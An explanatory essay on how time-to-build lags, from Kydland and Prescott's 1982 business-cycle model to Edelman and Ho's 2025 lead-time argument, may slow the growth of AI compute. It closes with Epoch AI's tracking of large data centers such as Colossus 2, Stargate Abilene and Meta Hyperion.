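# Time-to-build lags as a limit on the growth of AI compute

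## How economists came to model the time capital takes to build, 1960 to 1996

Time to build is the period between the start of an investment project and the point when a firm can use the new capital in production. Capital here means durable things used to make other things, such as factories, machines and office buildings. Investment is the part of an economy's output used to add to capital, and the capital stock is all the capital in place at one time. Spending on a new car plant counts as investment for many months before the plant makes a car.

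In 1982 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the time needed to build capital central to a model of the business cycle (the swings of output above and below its long-run trend). Since 2024 writers on AI, especially at the research group Epoch AI, have used the same idea to ask how fast compute, the computing capacity of AI chips, can grow. They usually speak of lead time, a looser term for the period from the decision to expand compute to its use. That period can include planning, permits, delivery and the deployment of a model as well as construction.

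Simpler models leave the delay out, or nearly so. Kydland (2004), in *Quantitative Aggregate Theory*, a Nobel lecture, gives the usual shortcut:

K(t+1) = (1 − δ) K(t) + I(t)

In the equation K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + I(t), K(t) is the capital stock at the start of period t, I(t) is investment during the period, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Whatever firms invest in one period is therefore in use in the next. This is close enough for a delivery van, but absurd for a steel mill if periods are three months long, because a company that had paid a quarter of the cost would own a quarter of a mill, already making steel. Firms in this model can also choose all their investment anew each quarter, although much of what real firms spend in a quarter goes on projects they committed to the year before.

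### Mayer's survey and the first models

Thomas Mayer had estimated the delay in 1960 from a survey of companies that were building new industrial plants or adding to old ones. Weighted by project size, the average time from the decision to invest to completion was 21 months. Construction of a typical plant took 15 months. In the half year or so before construction, companies drew up plans, arranged finance and placed their first large orders. A fifth of the plants took ten months or more to get from the first drawings to the start of construction. In 1977 Robert Hall used a different method and estimated an average lag of about two years. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, relied on Mayer's figures in a forerunner of the 1982 model.

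Kydland and Prescott thought Mayer's figures were, if anything, too low for a boom. They reasoned that if most firms decide to expand at about the same time, they queue for the same suppliers and deliveries are delayed, but they had no measurement of this effect. They also noted that larger projects generally take longer.

They wanted the delay to explain a pattern in American output. After a shock, the gap between output and its trend widened for a while before it peaked and closed, which they called momentum. Their model had no momentum when new projects became productive in the next period. They then spread the cost of each project over three periods, at 30, 30 and 40 percent, and assumed that it provided no services until it was finished. With this change, the effect of a lasting rise in productivity on employment and the production of durable goods was largest two periods after the rise.

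### The 1982 technology

Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, fitted a fuller model to quarterly data for the postwar United States. Its rules for building capital come down to three equations, which Tsoukalas (2009), in *Time to Build Capital*, writes out for a project of any number of stages, J. Let sᵢ(t) stand for the full value of all projects that are i stages from completion in quarter t. A firm that starts a project in quarter t adds it to the group with J stages left. From there every project moves one stage per quarter:

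sᵢ₋₁(t+1) = sᵢ(t), for i = 2, …, J

Only projects in their last stage join the capital stock, and they do so at the start of the following quarter:

K(t+1) = (1 − δ) K(t) + s₁(t)

Investment spending, meanwhile, is the sum of what firms pay in that quarter on every unfinished project, old and new:

I(t) = φ₁s₁(t) + φ₂s₂(t) + … + φ_J s_J(t)

Each φ is the share of a project's cost that falls due at that stage, and the shares add up to one. Prescott and Kydland set J at four quarters and split the cost equally, so that every φ is one quarter. (Their model also has inventories, which these equations leave out.)

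Take a plant that costs $100 million and that a company starts in the first quarter. Ignoring wear, its history runs as follows.

| Quarter | Stages left | Spending in the quarter | Spent so far | Usable capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $25 million | $25 million | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | $25 million | $50 million | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | $25 million | $75 million | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | $25 million | $100 million | 0 |
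| 5 | Finished | 0 | $100 million | $100 million |

By the end of the third quarter, the company has spent $75 million and has nothing it can use. Under the simple equation, it would already have $50 million of plant in use and another $25 million about to enter use.

The same arithmetic shows how investment can gain momentum. Suppose companies have been starting $100 million of plants every quarter for years, then raise that to $200 million from the first quarter of some year. Total investment spending rises from $100 million to $125 million in that quarter, then to $150 million, $175 million and, in the fourth quarter, $200 million, because the smaller cohorts started earlier take three more quarters to finish. The extra capital arrives only in the fifth quarter.

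Prescott and Kydland built their model to explain business cycles. Kydland later said they wanted to know how much of the cycle would have remained if technology shocks had been its only cause, with "technology" defined broadly enough to include oil shocks and new regulations. They first estimated well over half, and Kydland reported in 2004 that later work had settled near 70 percent.

The equations in the 1982 model put no limit on long-run growth. If firms raise the value of new projects by 5 percent every quarter, the value of finished projects also grows by 5 percent a quarter, one year behind. The model's delay is constant, so it postpones growth without lowering its rate. Growth would slow only while the delay was getting longer.

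Four quarters is too low an estimate for any one large plant, since Mayer's figure is 21 months, with 15 for construction alone. It makes more sense as an average over all capital. Tsoukalas chose three quarters for a model of manufacturing firms because capital in such a model includes both machines and the buildings that house them, and machines arrive much sooner.

### Tests and replies

Prescott and Kydland called two features of their model crucial: capital takes several periods to build, and how much people value leisure now depends on how much they have worked before. The second feature makes people more willing to shift work from one period to another. Prescott and Kydland judged the fit surprisingly good for such a simple model.

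Altug's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) estimated a very similar model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The results conflicted with the original ones. The model left unexplained much of the variance of investment in both structures (buildings and other fixed works) and equipment, a problem for a theory whose distinctive feature is how firms invest. The results also gave little support to the assumption about leisure, since Altug could generate much of the variation in hours worked without it.

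Geert Rouwenhorst made a more damaging criticism in 1991. According to *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2024), he showed that the 1982 results hardly depended on time to build and concluded that it was inessential to explaining fluctuations. Replies came only in 2006 and 2007, when Miguel Casares, Rochelle Edge and David Lucca each showed that the delay matters a good deal, at least for how monetary policy affects the economy, once a model has several kinds of capital that depend on one another and take different times to build. For example, a finished factory hall is of little use until its machines arrive. The 1982 model can't represent this because it has only one kind of fixed capital.

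Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, kept the four periods but changed when the money is spent. Early in a project, they reasoned, a company is mostly planning, which costs little, so nearly all the spending falls in the last three periods. In the example above, the $100 million plant might absorb $1 million in its first quarter and $33 million in each of the next three. With this change, the model accounted better for three facts about American business cycles: above-average growth tends to last for a few quarters, productivity moves before hours worked do, and business investment in both structures and equipment trails output. These facts all concern timing, so accounting for them better does not by itself answer Altug's complaint, which was about how much investment varies.

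### How long building takes

Later measurements have mostly confirmed that buildings take longer to build than machines. Tsoukalas reviewed these measurements and put the time at three to four quarters for equipment and two to three years for non-residential structures. Andrew Abel and Olivier Blanchard, for example, found an average delivery lag of three quarters for manufacturers' equipment.

Estimates of how long structures take to build differ partly because researchers start counting at different points. Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012), in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, separate the time to plan, which ends when construction starts, from the construction that follows. They use "time to build" only for the construction, a narrower use than the one here. Michael Montgomery counted construction alone and got a mean of 17 months for American non-residential structures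 between 1961 and 1991. Robert Krainer counted from the board's approval of an industrial project and got two to three years.

According to Millar and colleagues, only Mayer had measured the planning period directly before 2012, finding that it lasted seven months. Their data covered more than 80,000 American offices, hotels, shops and warehouses planned between 1999 and 2010. Planning took 17 months on average, and more than 28 months when they weighted each project by its cost. It lengthened by three to four months over the period, and they offer some anecdotal evidence that closer scrutiny by regulators was one cause. Adding a construction period like Montgomery's brings the total for an ordinary commercial building to nearly three years from the start of architectural plans to completion, far longer than four quarters. This total is rough because it combines two different samples.

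Fernandes and Rigato found similar delays, with a much longer tail, among large capital projects in India. The median was 2.5 years and the mean 3.5, and one project in ten took ten years or more. A project that cost 1 percent more took 0.18 percent longer, so one that cost ten times as much took about 50 percent longer.

### Uncertainty and the choice to wait

In the 1982 model, a firm that starts a project finishes it on schedule. Real companies can delay a project or stop halfway, and in 1987 Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck studied when they should. In their model, a firm can spend only so much per period on a project and earns nothing until it is complete, while the value of the finished plant rises and falls. The firm can pause at any time. It does best to build at full speed when that value is above a certain threshold and to spend nothing when it is below. The threshold is highest at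 the start, when all the cost still lies ahead, and falls as the work proceeds.

A company can gain by delaying a project that already looks profitable. Suppose a plant costs $100 million, half due now and half in a year. By then the company will know whether the finished plant is worth $170 million or $40 million, which are equally likely today. If it had to commit to the whole project now, it would expect to gain $5 million, because the plant's average value is $105 million. If it can stop after the first payment, it will do so on bad news rather than spend another $50 million to finish a plant worth $40 million. That option raises the expected gain to $10 million. If it instead waits a year and builds only on good news, it can expect to gain $35 million, minus whatever profit it loses by opening late. The company should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than $25 million.

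Majd and Pindyck's numerical examples, as Fernandes and Rigato summarize them, show that time to build strengthens the case for waiting to invest. The longer a plant takes to build, the longer the company's money is tied up earning nothing, and the harder it is to foresee the market in which the plant will open. But waiting also loses profit, and for a company that expects to lose its market to a faster rival, that loss could be most of the plant's value.

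Fernandes and Rigato present evidence from India on whether firms control the pace of construction. After 2015, audits by the country's central bank forced some commercial banks to set more money aside against bad loans, and companies that depended on those banks found credit harder to get. For a typical difference in exposure to this squeeze, a project's chance of completion in the following quarter rose by 6 percent, while new starts fell by 7.5 percent. Firms hurried the projects nearest to earning money and slowed the ones they had just begun. If construction ran on a fixed technical schedule, tighter credit should not have affected when projects already under way were finished.

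## The 2025 argument that longer lead times will slow AI compute

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform, and the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected power shortages to be the first limit, followed by chip shortages.

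A company that wanted more power than utilities already planned to supply would have to order it early. Builders could finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new transmission line took about ten, and new power plants had recently waited about five years for a grid connection. Sevilla and colleagues thought a company willing to pay for new power stations could get them if it planned three to five years ahead. They left open whether investors would put up hundreds of billions of dollars.

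In the September 2025 essay *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times*, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that the growth of compute will slow because investors will commit money only one step at a time and each step will take longer than the last. The essay ran in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's. In the same month, Epoch forecast in its own report on AI in 2030 that scaling would probably continue until then, according to its September newsletter (Epoch AI, 2025).

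Edelman and Ho do not cite Kydland and Prescott. They measure lead time from the planning of a new model to its deployment, and admit that the start and end points are vague. For a fab (a chip factory), lead time ends somewhere between the first chips and full production.

### Why each step would take longer

Edelman and Ho expect investors to be cautious because a mistake would be so expensive. Elon Musk's company xAI needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of its Colossus data center. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect companies to grow in steps of perhaps tenfold and to look at the returns from each step before paying for the next.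 Majd and Pindyck's model supports this caution, as long as the information gained is worth more than the profit lost by waiting.

Their estimates of how long each step takes are as follows.

| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
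| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Several of these figures are judgments based on cases that vary widely. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Edelman and Ho chose the low end because demand from AI may overcome some of the old bottlenecks. For a fab upgrade, they allow 12 to 18 months for the Dutch company ASML to deliver machines, plus time to install them and raise the share of working chips. A new American fab takes two and a half to three years to build, and permits and preparation can add more time.

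They take from the table a rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the midpoints of the rows, leaving out rented chips, rises by about 1.15 years per tenfold increase, so the rule fits. But the lead time rises unevenly, and it jumps from two years for the $30 billion upgrade to four and a half for the $300 billion fab. OpenAI's next decade of growth falls mostly in and beyond that range.

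Fernandes and Rigato's figure for Indian projects, about 50 percent more time for ten times the cost, can be used as a rough check. It would add one year to a two-year lead time. But the figure is for single projects, and a company that wants ten times as much compute can divide it among several sites.

### How delays affect growth

A constant delay, like the one in the 1982 model, leaves the growth rate alone only if orders keep growing on schedule. They may fall behind if revenue from existing compute has to pay for them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out a similar case for an economy that invests a fixed share of its output. If g is the growth rate without any delay and d is the average delay in years, the growth rate becomes:

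(√(1 + 4gd) − 1) / 2d

When the average delay d equals 1/g, where g is the growth rate without delays, growth falls to about 62 percent of g. For a company whose compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.2 a year (a continuous rate of 0.79), an average delay of 15 months would cut that factor to about 1.6. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the effect was small compared with the other uncertainties in their estimates. The effect is also weaker when outside investors pay for orders before the revenue comes in, as they do for AI companies.

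If lead times lengthen as orders get larger, growth slows even if every order is placed on time. Suppose orders grow 2.2 times a year, which means they take 2.9 years to grow tenfold, and each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time. Deliveries then take 3.9 years to grow tenfold, so compute grows only 1.8 times a year.

If investors refuse to start a new tenfold expansion until the last one is in use, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year, where L is the lead time in years. A lead time of one year allows growth of 10 times a year, two years allow 3.2 times, and the four and a half years needed for a new fab allow 1.7 times. At OpenAI's growth rate of 2.2 times a year, a tenfold expansion takes 2.9 years, so waiting would slow the company only if building and judging the returns together took longer than that. Two years of construction followed by a year of watching revenue would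 take almost exactly that long.

### From 2030 to 2035

Edelman and Ho apply their rule to OpenAI, which they estimate had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. They take the growth rate from annual spending, which was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025, so it applies to the compute stock only if spending and stock grow at the same rate. (By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year.) They write that at 2.2-fold growth, current trends lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

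The 2025 argument gives this calculation only in outline, so what follows is a reconstruction. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 67, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2 times a year. The one-year rule adds a year of lead time for each tenfold increase. A factor of 67 is 1.8 tenfold increases, so the trillion-dollar cluster has a lead time 1.8 years longer than a cluster of today's size. If OpenAI placed its orders on schedule, the cluster would come 1.8 years late, around 2032.

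The date moves to 2035 only if the delays accumulate. Each year's worth of growth, a factor of 2.2, adds 0.34 years to the lead time. If OpenAI starts each step only after finishing the one before, every delay also pushes back all the later steps. The step from $15 billion to $33 billion takes 1.2 years, the third step takes 1.9 and the fifth 2.5. The delays total about 4.9 years, which matches the published shift. By the end, compute is growing by a factor of only 1.3 a year.

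Later in the essay, Edelman and Ho allow that lead times might rise by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, although their forecast uses a full year. They don't explain the 8. The same reconstruction gives these times for each figure:

| Added lead time per tenfold | Years to $1 trillion, orders on schedule | Years to $1 trillion, each step waiting for the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
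| 4 months | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 8 months | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | 10.2 |

A forecast that starts in mid-2025 reaches $1 trillion in early 2034 in the 8-month case and in mid-2032 in the 4-month case. Investors' behavior matters at least as much as construction speed. In the 12-month case, slower construction alone explains 1.8 of the 4.9 years of delay. The other three years occur only if companies wait for one step before starting the next.

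### Whether companies have to wait

Edelman and Ho raise most of the objections themselves. Investors could stop waiting for product launches if benchmarks tracked economic value more closely, or if researchers learned to predict the economic returns from compute as they already predict a model's technical performance. Companies can also build a very large data center in phases, working on several buildings at once, although they may want to learn from the first building before starting the rest.

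Some investment commitments already exceeded returns in 2025. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) count OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project among existing commitments. Stargate weakens the claim that investors go one step at a time, but it doesn't refute it, because a company can still pay out such a sum in stages and cancel the later ones.

Construction might also go faster than the table shows. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Edelman and Ho consider one to two years typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, which could save a lot of time on a fab because American federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. Robots might speed up building, or AI systems might design better projects, but Edelman and Ho call this very speculative. They conclude that companies cannot shorten lead times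 enough to prevent a slowdown, though it could be smaller than they forecast.

A single lab can also outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips that existing fabs make. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world's total through the year, and thought the two companies might hold a much larger share of that total within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Until then, the four to five years it takes to build a new fab need not hold back either company.

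It remains unclear how much time a company can buy with extra money. Edelman and Ho say there is little evidence. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an economy that automates work with AI, money can buy any speed. The paper mentions that fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years to construct, but it represents this as a higher price and not as a delay. Each dollar's worth of new compute costs

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

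dollars, where x is the compute added per year as a multiple of the existing stock, a sets the size of the effect, and χ, which the authors put above 2, sets how steeply the cost rises. Take a = 1 and χ = 3 as an illustration. An economy that adds compute at a rate equal to its whole stock each year pays 2.3 times the normal price. At nine times its stock, it pays 37 times the normal price, but the compute still goes into use immediately.

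Full automation would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year in GATE, so the model's planner buys compute very quickly. Potlogea and Ho report that the optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The figure was still about 15 percent of output after they added uncertainty about how much work AI could automate and assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research. Edelman and Ho call the $25 trillion result dubious and note that GATE does not explicitly model serial delays, in which one stage cannot begin until another ends. The GATE paper lists electricity, chip factories and infrastructure as limits that its cost formula may not fully capture.

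Companies have a strong reason to pay for speed. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a 2026 analysis of ways to power American data centers, counts the compute lost during construction as a project cost, which it calls the "speed premium". The higher this premium, the more a company should be willing to pay to open a month sooner. But paying more does little to shorten the wait for a permit or a grid connection.

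### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

When growth in a lab's compute stock slows, its training runs may keep growing at the same pace for a while. Edelman and Ho thought frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, could keep enlarging their runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. Suppose a lab's largest run takes a tenth of its compute this year. If the lab's compute triples every year while its largest run grows fivefold, that run's share will exceed a quarter in two years, leaving a smaller share for experiments and customers.

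Some of that extra share would come from longer training runs, which also have a limit. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It estimated that runs stop being worth lengthening at about nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If the trend continued, runs would reach that length around 2027. On an Epoch AI podcast in September 2025, Edelman said she expected the growth of training compute to fall below fivefold a year within two years. Without longer runs, she put it at 2.5 to 3 times a year.

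Less compute also means fewer or smaller experiments, and so, Edelman and Ho reason, fewer discoveries of better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of both effects. They measure capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

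Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so AC is training compute adjusted for that efficiency. E is the compute used in experiments. A larger λ means experiments speed up progress more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

Both the time horizon and compute had grown at steady rates, which fits the model only if F is a power law. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

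To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because algorithms were nearly the same within each family. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, and the two families had similar slopes. They estimate that doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two families decisive. They also inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

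The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by the news site The Information. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028, then more slowly. The forecast therefore estimates the effect of a slowdown from any cause and does not test the argument about lead times. In the forecast, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

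The most distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the growth they need falls in the slow years. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would be delayed by one year, and one due four years later by four. Diminishing returns to compute, which the flattening may indicate, would lengthen the delays. In a version of the model that includes diminishing returns, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

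People would not necessarily be able to hand over every task of a month or less to an AI with a month-long time horizon. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. Data on long tasks is also limited. In its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest.

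The assumption most open to dispute is that compute, not research labor, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent. But AI research agents could multiply much faster than human staff. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls the shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to that scenario, but is not convinced by it. If Davidson is right, a lab waiting for its next data center could still make rapid progress on the chips it already has.

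## Data centers and their power supply since 2024

Edelman and Ho based their 2025 lead times for data centers on a handful of cases. Two months later, Epoch AI opened a public database that tracks large AI data centers from the first clearing of land, so those lead times can now be compared with actual projects. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 46 percent of the AI compute in use worldwide on December 3, 2026, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States.

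### How Epoch AI dates a data center

Epoch's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Free, low-resolution images arrive about every three days and show when builders clear land and add roofs. Sharper commercial images come less often but show the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans outside a building indicate how much hardware is inside. Epoch uses the fans to estimate IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, and checks the estimate against permits and company statements.

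Total facility power is higher than IT power because it includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch usually assumes it is 1.2 times IT power for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. Epoch calculates compute from the number of chips if a company discloses it, and otherwise from IT power and the chips the company was buying at the time. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

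Epoch AI dates three milestones at each site:

- Construction starts with the first visible clearing or building work.
- First operation is the first sign that the site is running. Without direct evidence, Epoch assumes that this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the chips and connect the network. If cooling or power is still missing by then, Epoch waits until it sees both.
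- The last milestone is one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), of total facility power. That is enough for around a million American homes.

These durations understate the full lead time because they leave out planning, which took 17 months on average for the commercial buildings that Millar and colleagues studied. They are also approximate, since Epoch expects 80 percent of its opening dates for the largest sites to be within three months. It expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch's model once gave an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken its condensers for cooling towers.

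### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the time from the start of construction to reaching one gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years. Some of those durations were forecasts, including the shortest, xAI's plan for its Colossus 2 site. The table below uses Epoch's more recent dates for five sites. The gigawatt dates are calculated from Epoch's estimates of compute, IT power and overhead.

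| Site | Construction starts | Months to first operation | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 16 | About 25 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 2024 | 4 | Smaller site |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 16 | About 29 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | 48 (projected) | 48 (projected) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 8 | About 16 |

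Edelman and Ho had allowed two to three years to build a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion. New Carlisle and Abilene fit that range, Colossus 2 was faster, and Hyperion will exceed it by at least a year. Size explains little of the difference. When each passed a gigawatt, Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion and Abilene about $31 billion, yet Abilene took nearly twice as long.

Construction has also taken longer than Epoch AI expected. In November 2025 it forecast that five sites would reach a gigawatt during 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville (near Atlanta) in March, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio in May and Abilene in July. New Carlisle was about two months late, which is within the margin of error, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were each about four months late. The other two had not reached a gigawatt by the end of November 2026. Epoch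 AI's *Data centers* then listed Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power and the Microsoft site at 636 MW, both below a gigawatt even with 40 percent added for overhead.

Some of this slippage may come from changes in the estimates. In June 2026 Epoch estimated Prometheus at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gave 536,000 at the start of October, and by late November the figure had risen to 770,000.

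### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it was told Colossus would take 24 months to build and that it finished in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar timeline, with work beginning on April 24, 2024, and 100,000 H100-equivalents running by September 2, 131 days later. But xAI was converting a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to construct the main building.

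According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, utilities told xAI that power for its Memphis data center would take years, and the company brought in mobile gas generators instead. Cleanview contrasts the four months xAI took with waits of more than five years in Virginia and on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Memphis is outside both, so the comparison does not show how long xAI would have waited. Grid equipment came later. The site's second substation, which connects it to high-voltage lines, was almost ready in March 2025, and the third had its cables by February 2026.

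xAI ran into legal trouble over the generators. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines operating at the site. Epoch cites a turbine permit from July 2025, eleven months after the first chips ran, and the law center's appeal over the gas permit.

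xAI repeated the approach at Colossus 2, where it started clearing land next to an existing building on February 28, 2025. Bisnow reported that the site had taken six months to reach 200 MW and might reach a gigawatt three months later. The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* are slower. The first 110,000 or so Nvidia processors, with 239 MW of IT power, were running by October 19, nearly eight months after the start. IT power rose to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, so the gigawatt came eight months after the first chips and not three.

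Colossus 2 has a large bank of batteries and gets its power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where Epoch thinks xAI may have expected faster approval. By late November 2026, the site had 1,246 MW of IT power and was the largest known AI data center. In August, Epoch expected a third building to bring it to 1,531 MW in February 2027.

### Stargate Abilene

At the Abilene data center, Crusoe is constructing eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, crews began clearing land for the first two buildings on May 31, 2024. The site already had a 200 MW substation, in place since 2022, and an expansion in 2024 gave it enough capacity for both buildings. Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025. Building 1 was fully running around September 26, and Building 2 followed in December.

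The next two buildings, 3 and 4, show how long the work inside can take. In January 2026, Building 3 appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment, and by late March both buildings looked complete from above. But on April 22 Oracle put the operating capacity at only 200 MW, the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch therefore dates the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In September, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW.

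Oracle gave no opening date for the last two buildings at Abilene. Epoch estimates that they will open on November 1, because Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened. If that guess is right, Abilene will then reach its full 824 MW of IT power and one gigawatt of facility power.

Crusoe started new buildings before it knew how well the earlier ones worked. Building 4 already had its roof when Building 1 opened. Meta likewise began clearing land for Hyperion about ten months before the first chips ran at Prometheus. Most of the delay in the 2025 forecast arises only if companies finish one step before starting another. These two companies overlapped their steps, though both could still cancel later phases.

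### Hyperion

Meta began clearing land at Holly Ridge, Louisiana, on December 20, 2024. By September 2026 it had finished three of nine buildings and nearly finished installing their cooling. Yet Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* listed no working compute on November 27, and it projects none until the end of 2028. The utility Entergy Louisiana expects to have two gas plants running beside the campus by then, with a combined capacity of 1,508 MW. Epoch believes all nine buildings will be in use at that point, with 1,117 MW of IT power. Another gas plant, due in 2029, would raise the IT power to 2,064 MW.

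The first buildings took 21 months, and their power supply will take four years. Two roofs were complete by April 2026, so the 150 days Epoch usually allows between a completed roof and first operation would have meant opening around September. Waiting for the gas plants adds more than two years. Some buildings could open sooner if Entergy found other power for them, but Epoch's timeline doesn't include an earlier opening.

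Hyperion's published dates are easy to misread because they refer to different stages of construction. In September 2025, Edelman and Ho expected its cluster of more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Two months later, Epoch gave January 2028 for the first phase alone. Later projections were more optimistic, and as late as November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Hyperion at 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. After a revision three weeks later, Hyperion is expected to pass 1.5 GW at the end of 2029, which matches the September 2025 estimate, and the first phase has slipped by almost a year.

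Meta plans to expand well beyond that stage. Epoch puts the cost through 2029 at $78 billion, while The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports that the campus is projected to cost more than $200 billion and will need ten gas plants with a combined capacity of over 7 GW.

### Records for a single site

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The estimate comes from only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch varied them at random to imitate measurement error, it got rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. A September analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the record for IT power doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3 times a year. Compute can grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

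Epoch also expected growth in the size of the largest data center to pause. It projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two openings would then bring the size of the largest site back to its trend: a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028.

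No other site has overtaken Colossus 2 so far. Abilene is second, with 1.02 million. Colossus 2 itself has grown to 1.475 million, a third more than the June projection. Epoch's trend line gives about 1.46 million for late November, so the record is on trend and the pause has not started.

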